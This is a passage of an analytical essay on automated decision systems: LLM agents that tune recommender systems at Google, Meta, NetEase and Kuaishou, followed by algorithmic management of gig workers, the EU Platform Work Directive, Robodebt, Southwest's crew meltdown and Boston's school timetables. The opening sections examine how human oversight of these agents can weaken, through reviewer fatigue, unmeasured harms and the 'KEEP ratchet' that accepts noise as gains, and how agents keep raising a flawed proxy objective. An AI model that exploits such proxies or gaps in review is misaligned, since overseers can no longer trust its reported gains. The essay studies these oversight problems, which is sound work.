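Other teams have divided the work differently. At Google Discover, a feed of recommended content, five agents tune the weights and thresholds that combine the predictions of many models (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *AgenticRecTune*). Every three days, Meta's CORAL reallocates limited resources, such as the number of candidate videos that each source may supply (Azhar, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *CORAL*). The Chinese company NetEase uses AutoLR to redesign the ranking models in its gaming-community app, DASHEN. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) reports 1,586 completed evaluations over several months.

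| System | Who sets the objective? | What enforces the limits? | Who approves a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube's self-evolving system | Engineers choose the north star metrics, and agents can rewrite the reward | A line in the prompt, then human review | Engineers, after the live test |
| AgenticRecTune | Engineers, in a written task file | A second agent that criticises each proposal | The people using the system, before each live test |
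| CORAL | The operator, who also sets a budget | Code that keeps every change within the budget | Nobody approves individual changes, but a person supervises |
| AutoLR | Engineers, who also list protected metrics | Code that rejects candidates which harm a protected metric too much | Engineers, before the live test and again before full launch |

In all four systems people set the final goal, though agents may edit some of the accompanying instructions. The task file in AgenticRecTune lists the metrics to raise, the metrics to protect and the permitted range of each setting. One agent then adds lessons from past experiments to the file and narrows the ranges, so that later proposals avoid settings that did badly. Engineers can read these changes, but someone has to keep checking them, because a range that is too narrow would exclude good settings without anyone having decided to do so.

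AgenticRecTune also improved on settings that engineers had tuned by hand. In the final stage of Discover's ranking, it raised a diversity metric by 3.43% and two engagement metrics by 0.21% and 0.29%. The hand-tuned settings were therefore inside the Pareto frontier, as Facebook's old weight on the angry reaction seems to have been. Wu and colleagues say the agents found that some settings interacted in important ways that engineers had overlooked.

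The systems differ most in how they enforce limits. CORAL's language model proposes an allocation, and ordinary code then replaces any proposal that exceeds the budget with the closest one that fits, so the final allocation stays within budget even if the model reasons badly. Suppose the budget is 100 candidates and the model proposes taking 60, 35 and 20 from three sources, a total of 115. The code takes five from each source, giving 55, 30 and 15, because this allocation fits the budget with the smallest sum of squared changes to the proposal.

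CORAL can guarantee this because it can calculate the cost of an allocation before using it. Users' reactions are known only afterwards, so no code can offer the same guarantee for satisfaction. ACT has to estimate such metrics, and AutoLR checks its protected metrics on past data. AgenticRecTune relies on the judgement of its second agent. In a test on one ranking stage, adding that agent increased the gain in an engagement metric from 0.29% to 0.75%. This suggests that the agent picks better proposals, but not that it reliably stops harmful ones.

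*LLMs as Orchestrators* (Zhang, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) reports an offline experiment that supports leaving firm limits to code. The system it tested built shopping recommendations from Amazon review data under rules such as a minimum number of different sellers. Every list complied when code handled these rules, compared with 72% without that code. Removing the language model that coordinated the search left compliance at 100% and made the recommendations only slightly worse.

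Code can still enforce a badly chosen limit. AutoLR keeps a candidate if it passes the checks on protected metrics and its offline score beats the current model's by a set margin. The candidate then becomes the baseline for later experiments. If the margin is 0.001, a useless change that passes the checks and scores 0.0012 higher by luck becomes the new baseline. The NetEase engineers call this the "KEEP ratchet", because such errors add up and look like steady improvement.

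Nobody knows how often this happened. If chance alone made score differences vary with a standard deviation of 0.0006, about 5% of useless changes would clear a margin of 0.001. AutoLR kept 3.8% of candidates in one part of the app and 5.0% in the other. The controller has an option to raise the margin when scores are noisy, but it was switched off, and the team had kept no suitable measurements of the noise. NetEase's nine reported launch records all show gains with users, but engineers had picked those candidates for live testing, so we can't tell from them how many of the others were real improvements.

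The papers' claims about automation don't always match their descriptions of who approves changes. Wu and colleagues write that AgenticRecTune "no longer requires human effort", but they also say its users must review each A/B test before it starts. People have the least say over individual changes in CORAL, which applies each new allocation to the live service while a person tracks its decisions and their effects.

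CORAL's record so far is good. On a video service, its first attempt produced a small gain in watch time. Its second moved resources too aggressively and produced no measurable benefit. After several more cycles, it reached an allocation that raised viewing sessions by 0.16% and watch time by 0.15% at no extra cost. On another service, it saved millions of dollars a year in computing capacity without a detectable loss of engagement.

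However, CORAL's memory covers only its last three cycles, or nine days, while Sigerson and colleagues reported that a ranking change can take more than a month to have its full effect on daily users. A slow harm could therefore appear after the decision that caused it has dropped out of the agent's memory. The person supervising CORAL would need a longer record than the agent has.

### Does this free people to set goals?

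Several of these teams expect engineers to spend less time on experiments and more on deciding what the system should do. Wang and colleagues envisage engineers defining "strategic guardrails, ethical constraints, and the long-term vision". Meta's Ranking Engineer Agent runs experiments on advertising models for days or weeks at a time, and Meta (2026) says it leaves people to oversee "key strategic decision points".

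Another Meta project gives this prediction some support. In *MLE Agents*, Li, Liang and Raj (2026) used agents to improve the models that rank suggested searches. The agents' first objective was to predict clicks accurately. That objective gave too much credit for easy cases, in which the user was obviously heading for a particular page, and the agents' improvements often failed to carry over to real use. The agents could have kept raising that score indefinitely. Engineers, not the agents, found the problem and wrote a new objective, with a weight of 0.3 on predicting clicks and 0.7 on predicting what users did next.

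Under the new objective, the agents tested 1,097 changes and accepted 325. The final model raised the number of searches by 0.23%, with a margin of error of 0.15 percentage points. The engineers' work on the objective was probably essential to this result. But the second campaign also had a better search method, so comparing the two campaigns can't isolate the effect of the engineers' work.

The final model also made suggestions appear more slowly. The agents' scores would not have revealed this because their objective did not include speed. Engineers learned of it because the live test had a separate guardrail for display time, and they accepted the delay in return for the extra searches. People were setting goals here, but only at the end, when the model was finished and they had to choose between speed and searches.

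If the company had not measured display time, a review of the metrics would have missed the delay as well. This is the main weakness of having people check the numbers that agents collect. Reviewers can catch harm to a metric that the agents ignored, but not harm to something that nobody measures, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem suggests that a strong optimiser will do the most damage to what is unmeasured. Their remedy is to revise the objective regularly, which depends on people keeping pace with the software. A company that runs ten times as many experiments but still reconsiders its metrics once a year is therefore making the problem worse.

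More experiments also mean more results to check. With twenty independent guardrails, a harmless experiment has a 64% chance of raising at least one false alarm. A team that runs five harmless experiments a week would have about three to look into. At 100 a week it would have about 64, which would take 32 hours at half an hour each. If none of the 100 changes had any effect, two or three would still show a statistically significant improvement in the main metric by chance.

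*AgentX* (2026), a report on a similar system at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, gives figures for this trade-off. Each automated worker ran about 12 experiments at once, compared with 1.5 for an engineer, but only 2.7% of its ideas led to a launch, compared with 5.1% of an engineer's. Each launch took about 37 ideas, compared with 20 for an engineer, all of which needed screening. Software did much of this screening. Of the 268 failed ideas, 65% failed because another experiment was already using the same setting, which a program can check.

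Evidence from programming suggests that people find it hard to keep reviewing work carefully as the volume grows. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of 239 developers, 77.8% reported having more code changes to review since AI-written changes became common. Developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) linked AI-written code to a heavier burden on reviewers, leading to fatigue and shallow or missed reviews.

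Reviewers' behaviour has also changed. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code on GitHub. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments per review fell by 22% between the earliest tenth of their reviews and the latest tenth. Over the same months, approval of human-written code in the same projects fell.

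These reviewers may have grown careless, or the code may have improved and deserved less criticism. Yu and colleagues think it more likely that the reviewers grew careless as their workload increased, but they didn't measure the code's quality directly. The reviews also date from the first seven months of 2025, and coding agents have become much better since. Reading code differs from reading A/B test results, so the study shows a risk for ranking teams but doesn't show that the same thing has happened to them.

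Companies can limit the workload by choosing what people review. In Li and colleagues' project, engineers reviewed and tested one final model instead of judging 1,097 experiments. A fault in that model could come from any change it contains, but the team saved each accepted change separately, so engineers can rebuild the model step by step until they find the cause. Kuaishou's software blocks severe guardrail breaches, refers moderate ones to people and only records changes in less important metrics. Reviewers can then focus on close cases, but exceptions to a guardrail become possible when the gain is large enough.

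Automatic guardrails are more consistent than busy people. ACT checks every experiment against the same levels and repeats the calculation as conditions change, while an engineer who tunes weights by hand may stop at a slightly different level each time, or skip the job when a deadline is near. A mistake in an automatic limit would affect every experiment, as with AutoLR's margin, but engineers can then correct it in one place. Letting software enforce the limits that people can state and measure probably makes these systems easier to manage.

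It is much less certain that engineers will use the time they save to think about goals. The companies measured experiments, launches, costs and changes in metrics, but published no comparable figures on how long engineers spend choosing metrics, how often they reconsider them, or whether they choose them better than before. A company could just as easily run more experiments or employ fewer engineers.

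Some of the predictions also concern systems with less human control than the ones that produced the results. Azhar and colleagues expect automated guardrails to gradually replace CORAL's human supervisor. At NetEase, Zhang and colleagues hope to extend AutoLR to live testing and then full launch. Engineers currently approve both steps, so the harm from the KEEP ratchet is mostly limited to wasted experiments. If software approved them too, a change whose recorded improvement wasn't real could reach users, unless NetEase first adds the repeat tests that its engineers recommend.

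## What does the algorithmic management of workers show?

*Algorithmic management* is the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate, pay or discipline workers. People can scroll past a bad recommendation from similar software, but workers have to carry out the decisions of software that assigns their work, and they can lose pay or a job because of a bad one. Delivery and ride-hailing apps depend on algorithmic management to match customers with workers quickly and to supervise a large, scattered workforce, according to *Platform work* (2025), a dossier from Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions. The software plans routes, forecasts demand, adjusts prices and tracks workers' locations. It also collects figures such as delivery times and customer satisfaction, which platforms use to reward or discipline workers and to decide who gets later jobs.

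### From goals to one courier's instructions

In this invented example, a meal has to reach a customer within 30 minutes, and three couriers are free. For each courier, the software predicts the delivery time, the pay it would have to offer and the chance that they will decline.

| Courier | Predicted delivery time | Pay for the job | Chance of declining | Time worked today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
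| Ana | 18 minutes | €6.00 | 10% | 5 hours |
| Ben | 24 minutes | €4.50 | 5% | 6 hours |
| Carla | 15 minutes | €5.00 | 10% | 9 hours 48 minutes |

Working hours enter as a constraint. If the legal limit is ten hours a day, the job would take Carla three minutes past it, so the software rules her out although she is the fastest. The other goals enter as a weighted sum, and the courier with the lowest score gets the order:

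score = minutes + 2 × pay in euros + 10 × chance of declining

The last term accounts for the roughly ten minutes the platform loses when a courier declines and the software has to find another. Ana scores 18 + 12 + 1 = 31 and Ben scores 24 + 9 + 0.5 = 33.5. The lower score wins, so Ana gets the order. If a manager doubled the weight on pay to 4, Ben would get it, with 42.5 to Ana's 43. Ana's phone shows her only a restaurant, an address and a time, not the scores or weights.

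Large platforms assign many orders together, which makes a single assignment harder for a courier to understand. Suppose Ana would need 10 minutes to deliver one order and 14 to deliver another, while Ben would need 12 minutes for the first and 25 for the second. Giving Ana the first order and Ben the second takes 35 minutes in total, while swapping them takes 26. The software therefore gives Ana the second order, even though it takes her longer. She can't work out why, because she doesn't know Ben's times, but a dispatcher could explain it by showing her the two totals. With thousands of orders, staff can still make this comparison by forcing the assignment the courier expected, solving the problem again and seeing how much worse the total becomes.

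### When the model leaves out a fact

In the single-meal example, the software predicted 18 minutes for Ana because its map shows a bridge between her and the restaurant. If the bridge is closed and the detour adds 15 minutes, she needs 33 minutes and cannot meet the 30-minute promise. Ben is already on the restaurant's side of the river and could still deliver in 24 minutes. Ana's assignment satisfies every constraint in the model, even though she can't deliver on time. Correcting her predicted time would have been enough to send the order to Ben.

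Ana can now accept the order and arrive late, or decline it and lower her acceptance rate. Either way, the map's error goes on her record as her own, and she may lose later jobs because of it. An acceptance rate counts refusals but not the reasons for them, so workers can feel pressure to accept even dangerous jobs. Drivers in a dozen countries told Human Rights Watch that they took unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk (Simet and Bacciarelli, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, 2026).

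Software that learns from past trips can correct for a lasting obstacle such as a steep hill, but not for every courier. Suppose four couriers in five ride electric bikes and climb the hill in 4 minutes, while the fifth rides an ordinary bike and takes 10. If the software forecasts the average of 5.2 minutes for everyone, it will be right on average, but the ordinary cyclist will be almost 5 minutes late every time. A manager who watches only average lateness will not see the problem. Engineers could fix the forecast by recording the type of bike, once somebody tells them about it.

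In 2020, a court in Bologna ruled on a real omission of this kind. The delivery company Deliveroo had a system that reduced riders' access to shifts if they had missed work. Simet and Bacciarelli report that it did so even when riders had been sick or on strike, and that the court found the penalty unlawful. Suppose a rider books 20 shifts and misses two through illness. The rider's attendance rate is 18/20, or 90%, the same as for someone who missed two by oversleeping. If sick days are excluded, it is 18/18, or 100%. Eurofound cites this ruling and another from Palermo as examples of how allocating work by performance metrics can discriminate, since the metrics may ignore disabilities or caring responsibilities.

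The attendance rate is about as simple as a metric can be. It was flawed because it left out the reason for an absence, and simplifying it further would not have helped. Correcting it would mean including the reason or letting a person make exceptions.

### What managers report

Managers in ordinary companies also use such tools. *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports on a survey of 6,047 mid-level managers in six countries, carried out for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Interviewers telephoned the managers, who all worked at firms with at least 20 employees, between June and August 2024. The OECD's brief on the results, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, gives the share of firms that use at least one tool of each type.

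| Country or group | Any tool | Tools that instruct workers | Tools that monitor them | Tools that evaluate them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

These rates are high partly because the definition is broad. A firm counts if it uses any of 15 kinds of tool, with or without AI, including software that allocates shifts or records working time. Only 14% of firms across all six countries use software to sanction poor performance.

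Among managers whose firms use the tools, 27% reported that they could not follow the logic of the software's decisions or recommendations, and 28% that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision. While 64% had at least one concern, 60% felt that the tools had improved their own decisions, because they had more information, decided faster and had more freedom to decide. At least 24% must therefore have reported both a concern and better decisions.

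The 27% figure is the closest thing to a direct measure of whether managers understand such software, but Milanez and colleagues only asked managers which problems they had observed. They did not test whether anyone at the firm or its supplier could explain a given decision. A shift manager may be unable to follow a scheduling tool because it is too complex, or because the supplier's manual is poor. Some of the other 73% may never have tried to understand the software they use.

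American firms use the most tools, with more than three quarters of American managers reporting at least ten of the 15 kinds. The United States also had the largest share of managers with concerns. This may be because more software is harder to manage, or because American firms are much more likely to use software to evaluate staff, which raises worries unrelated to complexity. A comparison of six countries can't separate the two explanations.

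Nearly 90% of managers said their firm had at least one safeguard, such as guidelines, audits or a complaints channel. According to the OECD brief, nobody has yet established how well these work. Guidelines were the most common safeguard, but a firm can have long guidelines without naming who is accountable for a wrong decision.

Managers also have to deal with workers who try to outwit the software. *Algorithmic management and worker agency* (*Human Relations*, May 2026) examines whether workers who resist algorithmic management, a practice it calls "algoactivism", inadvertently strengthen the systems they oppose. It is based on 37 interviews with managers of digital labour platforms.

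For example, suppose the software adds €1 to the pay for an order each time a courier declines it, and a group of couriers agree to decline everything below €8. The platform might respond by reserving the best orders for couriers who accept at least 80% of offers. That would break up the agreement and give the software more control over every courier. It would also penalise Ana for declining an order because of a closed bridge, since the acceptance rate counts her refusal the same as a tactical one. Managers would then have one more rule to consider, and the software's lack of data about the bridge would do more harm than before. Facebook's managers had a similar difficulty when publishers adapted to the 2018 ranking.

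Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* (2026) reports on a survey of almost 4,000 platform workers in 15 EU countries, which the agency carried out with the European Labour Authority. The respondents work online, as software developers, teachers or people who do very small paid tasks, and do not include couriers or drivers. Some 78% said that a platform tracked their time, 67% that it monitored their communications and 53% that it recorded their screens or keystrokes. Between 20% and 27% worked through platforms that immediately suspend or dismiss people whose work falls below a set standard.

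The agency classed 43% of respondents as under "comprehensive control", which combines heavy surveillance with rankings or points, little choice of tasks, and penalties for poor performance. Only 14% were under low control. More than half of the software developers were under comprehensive control, even though such complex work might seem hard to supervise automatically. Eurofound thinks platforms probably do this by splitting professional services into small tasks. The survey does not cover how well anyone at the platforms understands the software that manages the workers.

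### Drivers suspended by software

In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined the ride-hailing company Uber almost €825 million for deactivating drivers' accounts automatically. *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Sterling, Reuters) reports that the case concerns incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems flagged drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking unnecessary detours to inflate fares or accepting trips they did not intend to complete, and suspended them. The regulator also found that software had permanently closed some accounts because of low customer ratings.

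The case began in 2020, when a French human rights association complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers. France's data protection regulator, CNIL, worked with its Dutch counterpart on the investigation. CNIL's notice of the fine, *Automated decisions* (2026), summarises the Dutch finding as a "complete absence of human intervention" in the decisions.

That absence matters when drivers take detours. An honest driver avoiding a closed road takes a longer route than the map suggests, just as a cheat does. Someone with a traffic report could often tell the two apart in a few minutes.

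Even accurate software can wrongly flag many honest people when fraud is rare. Suppose a hypothetical platform has 10,000 drivers, of whom 100 cheat. Its software catches 90 of the cheats and wrongly flags 1% of the 9,900 honest drivers, which is 99 people. It classifies almost 99% of all drivers correctly, but more than half of the 189 it flags are innocent. If a reviewer spends 15 minutes on each flagged driver, checking all 189 takes about 47 hours, a little over a week's work for one person.

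Real error rates may also be high. Simet and Bacciarelli describe a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those workers, or around one in seven of everyone surveyed, were later cleared. Human Rights Watch campaigns for platform workers, and the people who answered may have had worse experiences than most. But the result suggests that later reviews often found something the software had missed.

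Uber disputes the Dutch decision and plans to appeal. The company told Reuters that its suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivation. It also called the fine disproportionate, since it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Sterling notes that courts often reduce or overturn fines of this size after years of appeals.

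The two sides disagree about whether a person made the decisions, but neither has suggested that the software was too complicated for a person to check. According to CNIL, the Dutch authority had already fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly, but a company can fail to do that even when its own staff fully understand the system.

### What the EU requires of platforms

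About 43 million people in the EU work through digital platforms. *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, sets rules for the software that manages them. Member states had to write the rules into national law by 2 December 2026.

| Subject | What a platform must do |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | Tell workers in plain language which main parameters the software uses, how important each is, and on what grounds it may suspend them |
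| Oversight | Employ enough trained staff with the authority to override the software, and evaluate its effects at least every two years |
| Serious decisions | Have a human being take any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account |
| Explanation | Explain any decision that the software took or supported, and provide a contact person who can discuss the reasons |
| Review | Answer a worker's request for review in writing within two weeks |
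| Repair | Correct decisions that infringe a worker's rights, or pay compensation, and change or stop using the system where necessary |

Platforms must also give workers written reasons for serious decisions, such as a suspension, by the day the decision takes effect. Staff who oversee the software are protected from dismissal for doing so, which matters if overriding it costs the company money. When a platform plans a substantial change to its software, workers' representatives may bring in an expert of their choice. If the platform has more than 250 workers in the country, it must pay the expert's reasonable costs.

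The courier example shows that the rules on disclosure and explanation serve different purposes. With disclosure, Ana and Ben would learn that a minute counts for one point, a euro for two and a refusal that is certain for ten. Ben still could not work out why he didn't get the order, because that depends on Ana's figures. He would need an explanation of the particular decision, such as "another courier could deliver six minutes sooner for €1.50 more". Carla could simply be told that she would have gone three minutes over the legal limit. Decisions that depend on a single constraint are usually easier to explain than those that depend on a sum of points.

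Read literally, the directive can require a platform to correct a decision before it has to reply to the worker's request. The platform has two weeks from the request to reply, but only two weeks from the original decision to correct it. If a platform suspends a driver on the 1st of the month and the driver complains on the 10th, the correction is due by the 15th and the reply by the 24th. National laws may have to settle which date counts.

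The directive also changes what the software may optimise. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Employees are entitled to a minimum wage, which becomes a constraint on the software. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a survey of about 1,000 delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux who earned less than €4 an hour after expenses, roughly a third of the French minimum wage. A system that minimises pay per delivery can produce such earnings even when its calculations are correct. If Ana earns €6 for an 18-minute job and then waits 30 minutes for the next one, she makes €7.50 an hour before expenses, but her score doesn't include the waiting time.

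The directive does not cover ordinary employers, such as a supermarket that schedules its own staff, even if they use the same software as a digital labour platform. The AI Act's *Article 14* will require human oversight of certain high-risk AI systems from December 2027, but many of the tools in the OECD's survey do not use AI.

Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia were the only EU countries to meet the deadline for implementing the directive, according to Haász (2026) in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* ("Only four countries met the deadline to protect food couriers, taxi drivers and parcel carriers"). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had put parts of the directive into law, while Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status. Stawiska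 (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, reported for EUobserver that unions feared some governments would weaken existing labour laws.

On the day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted only three countries, leaving out Lithuania, and found that eight, including Germany and Denmark, had not even published a draft. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that the European Commission responded on deadline day by urging governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively". Workers in the other 23 countries have some protection in the meantime, because the EU's general data protection law, on which the Uber fine rests, already restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people.

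### Complexity or employers' choices?

Some of the opacity is technical. Eurofound says people can usually trace hand-written rules, but even the developers of learned models may struggle to understand them. Google's engineers drew much the same contrast. Eurofound adds that workers may not know the rules even when the code is readable.

Most of the harm described above doesn't depend on that kind of opacity. Deliveroo's system ignored the reasons for an absence, which a form could have recorded. The Dutch regulator objected that no person took part in Uber's decisions. An employer can end uncertainty about who is accountable by naming someone. These cases involve choices about what to record, how many people to employ and how much to tell workers. None involves a manager who had the time, the authority and access to the software, and still could not explain or repair a decision. Such managers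 may exist, but court and regulatory cases are a poor way to find them, because a regulator can fine a company for leaving people out of decisions without asking whether they would have understood the system.

Employers have a legitimate reason for some secrecy. If Uber published the exact length of detour that triggers a suspension, a dishonest driver could stay just below it. Google's engineers had a similar worry about revealing their ranking signals. That risk justifies keeping the threshold confidential, but it's a weak reason for refusing to tell a suspended driver which trip looked suspicious. An honest driver needs to know which trip it was to explain that a road was closed.

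Algorithmic management also brings efficiency gains. According to Eurofound, the software shortens searches for customers and workers, widens the choice of jobs, and can warn of dangerous routes or bad weather. Meituan's average delivery time fell by about a fifth after it introduced automated dispatch. Eurofound lists heavier workloads, time pressure and a loss of autonomy among the drawbacks. A platform can keep the gains from fast matching while employing people to decide suspensions and hear complaints, because suspensions and complaints are far less frequent than assignments.

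Employers also expect software to treat workers more consistently than human managers do, but managers disagree about whether it does. American managers in the OECD survey commonly thought the tools reduced bias, while those in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no effect or an increase. The trouble with Deliveroo's rule was its consistency, since it treated a sick rider like one who had not bothered to turn up. But engineers can correct such a mistake in one place, as with YouTube's automatic guardrails, whereas a company with 50 biased supervisors has to deal with each of them.

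The directive should produce better evidence on whether these systems are too complex to manage, because it will require platforms to give written reasons for suspensions and employ trained people who can override the software. If platforms then give clear and accurate reasons on time, their earlier silence was mostly a choice. If well-staffed teams still can't explain why their software acted as it did, or keep causing new faults when they fix old ones, the systems have become too complex for the people who run them.

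## Are failures of large automated decision systems failures of complexity?

Court cases about workers seldom test whether anyone could have understood the software. Large public systems provide better evidence on this question, because inquiries, regulators and operators have published how the systems worked and who knew what. The five cases below differ in how hard the calculation was and how good the outcome was. They are hand-picked, so they can't show how common each kind of failure is, but they can show whether hard calculations and bad outcomes go together.

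### Robodebt and the averaging rule

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government ran an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover money it believed it had overpaid to welfare recipients. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a financial regulator's overview of the official inquiry, notes that the scheme covered payments going back to 2010–11 and relied heavily on "income averaging". The software compared a person's yearly income in tax records with the income the person had reported each fortnight while on benefits. If the two did not match and the person could not supply evidence such as old payslips, the software divided the yearly figure by 26 and used the result as the person's income for every fortnight.

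Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 in that fortnight. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job and correctly claims A$500 for each of the remaining 13 fortnights. Over the year she earned A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

| | Using her real earnings | Using the average |
|---|---|---|
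| Earnings in each fortnight on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$6,500 | A$650 |
| Apparent debt | A$0 | A$5,850 |

She owes nothing, yet the rule produces a debt equal to 90% of what she received. Averaging is reliable only for people who earn about the same every fortnight. An expert who wrote a report for the inquiry explained in The Conversation that people without standard full-time hours are unlikely to do so. Averaging is a particular problem for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

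According to *Accountability and justice*, a Senate inquiry report, the Australian government raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. It pursued about 381,000 of them, often through private debt collectors, for almost A$752 million. *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement by the Prime Minister of a later government, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000.

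Many people understood the fault. Lawyers in the social services department advised before the launch that averaging income in this way did not fit the law. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes numerous tribunal decisions that ruled against averaging while the scheme continued. The department did not appeal against these decisions, so no higher ruling forced it to stop. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government did not stop raising debts from averaged income alone until November 2019. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced all debts based on averaging to zero.

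Officials had reasons to persist with the scheme. It was expected to bring large budget savings, and it reduced staff work because recipients now had to find evidence that officials had previously sought from employers. Politics also helped keep it going. The Commissioner, Catherine Holmes, wrote in a passage reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) that the evidence showed welfare fraud was "miniscule", but that ministers had given a different impression for years because anti-welfare rhetoric is "easy populism".

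Complexity in the software did not cause any of this. If anything, the rule was too simple for a benefits system in which entitlement depends on earnings in each fortnight, and the remedy was to use more data.

### Southwest's lost crews

Southwest Airlines faced a much harder calculation. In December 2022 a winter storm disrupted its operations in Denver and Chicago, and the disruption spread through its whole network. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023) reports 16,900 cancelled flights and over two million stranded passengers. Fortune (2023) reports that the disruption cost Southwest more than $1.1 billion before the penalty, and that cancellations multiplied when a crew rescheduling system couldn't keep up.

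Crew recovery software starts from a list of where every pilot and flight attendant is, how many hours each may still work, and which flights need a crew. It searches for the cheapest set of new assignments that follows the rest rules. One cancelled flight can disrupt several others. A crew stuck in Denver can't fly the afternoon departure from Phoenix, which leaves that flight's passengers and aircraft in the wrong place too. Southwest's planes mostly fly from city to city instead of returning to a hub, so its crews were scattered across the country.

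According to the company, its software was designed to fix problems with upcoming flights, but cancellations were so late and so numerous that it was still working on flights after their departure times had passed. Staff had to match crews to aircraft by hand. They also had to find the crews, because the records no longer showed where everyone was, and many crew members spent hours on hold trying to report their location. The next cancellation could undo an assignment that a scheduler had just completed.

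A small shortfall in repair speed is enough to cause this. Suppose staff and software can together repair 300 assignments an hour. If the storm breaks 250 an hour, a backlog of 500 disappears in ten hours. If it breaks 350, the backlog doubles to 1,000 in the same time. Repairs also become less reliable as the crew records get older, so the real repair rate falls as the backlog grows, and a system that has worked well for years can fail within a day.

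Southwest recovered by cutting its schedule to about a third for several days while it moved crews and planes back into position. This is some of the best evidence in any of the cases that complexity caused the failure, since the same staff with the same tools could cope once there were fewer flights.

But other airlines went through the same storm and, as Skift (2023) notes, recovered quickly. They also schedule thousands of crew members under strict rest rules. Southwest's limit therefore depended on its tools and its network. The company later invested billions in technology, de-icing equipment and better crew coordination, some of which it could have bought earlier.

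The penalty was for violations of consumer protection law, so it doesn't settle how much of the blame belongs to management. Travel Weekly's *DOT fines Southwest a record $140 million for operational meltdown* reports that the settlement also closed a separate investigation into whether Southwest had scheduled more flights than it could reasonably expect to fly. According to ch-aviation, the airline accepted the penalty without agreeing with the regulator's findings.

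### Boston's school start times

Software solved a scheduling problem for Boston's public schools that was as large as an airline's. A school bus can serve several schools in one morning if they start at different times. Suppose a district has three schools, each needing 20 buses, and a bus needs an hour between one school and the next. The district needs 60 buses if all three schools start at 8:30, but only 20 if they start at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30.

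A hundred schools with three possible start times each give 3^100 timetables, or about 5 × 10^47. The cost of each timetable depends on the bus routes, which are themselves hard to optimise. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, in *Optimizing schools' start time and bus routes*, split the problem into two parts.

Their software assigns students to stops and builds several sets of routes for each school, some with fewer buses and some with shorter rides. It then chooses one set per school so that buses can move efficiently between schools. The news site The 74 reports that this took 30 minutes, compared with 3,000 hours for a team of ten staff.

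Working out full bus routes for every possible timetable of start times would take too long, so the software estimates transport cost from pairs of schools. Each pair's cost depends on the two start times, which determine whether the schools can share buses. The software adds other goals to this cost, such as later starts for teenagers and earlier finishes for young children, and then improves the timetable by changing a few schools' times at each step. Officials could vary the weights on the goals to see what each one cost.

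The three-school example shows the main conflict, which is between avoiding early starts and using fewer buses. Medical evidence suggests that early starts harm teenagers' health. If the district therefore bars its high school from the 7:30 slot, it can still manage with 20 buses, but only if one of the two elementary schools starts at 7:30. If no school starts at 7:30, two of them must share a slot and the district needs 40 buses, whatever software it uses.

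In December 2017 the school committee unanimously approved a policy of changing school start times. By the district's figures, the resulting timetable would have raised the share of high school students starting after 8 a.m. from 27% to 94%. Parents objected as soon as they saw the times for their own schools. Many elementary schools would start and finish much earlier, so parents would have to find afternoon childcare or change their working hours, with only months to prepare. The superintendent withdrew the timetable within weeks.

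Dimitris Bertsimas later told an audience that when a change hurts people's own children, "it is hard to see the big picture", according to K-12 Dive. That is probably true, but the parents were right about how the change would affect them. A timetable can improve the average while moving one school's start time by two hours, and a better average doesn't help a family that loses its childcare. The model could have limited how far any school's start time moved, but that would have reduced the benefits, and someone would have had to decide by how much.

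The district understood the proposal, predicted its effects and withdrew it before any child's school day changed. It lacked agreement about who should bear the burden. It kept the bus-routing software, which did not change any school's start time. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* reports that the district used the software two years in a row and cut its fleet by 7% in the summer of 2017. Bertsimas and colleagues put the savings at $5 million a year.

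### Dispatching electricity

Electricity grids are more complex than any of these systems, and people manage them every day. Supply must match demand at every moment, and a line that carries too much power can overheat, sag into a tree and fail. Grid operators use software to choose the output of each generator, a process called *security-constrained economic dispatch*. In American markets, the software typically runs every five minutes. It minimises the cost of generation while keeping every line within its limit, even if any single line or generator fails.

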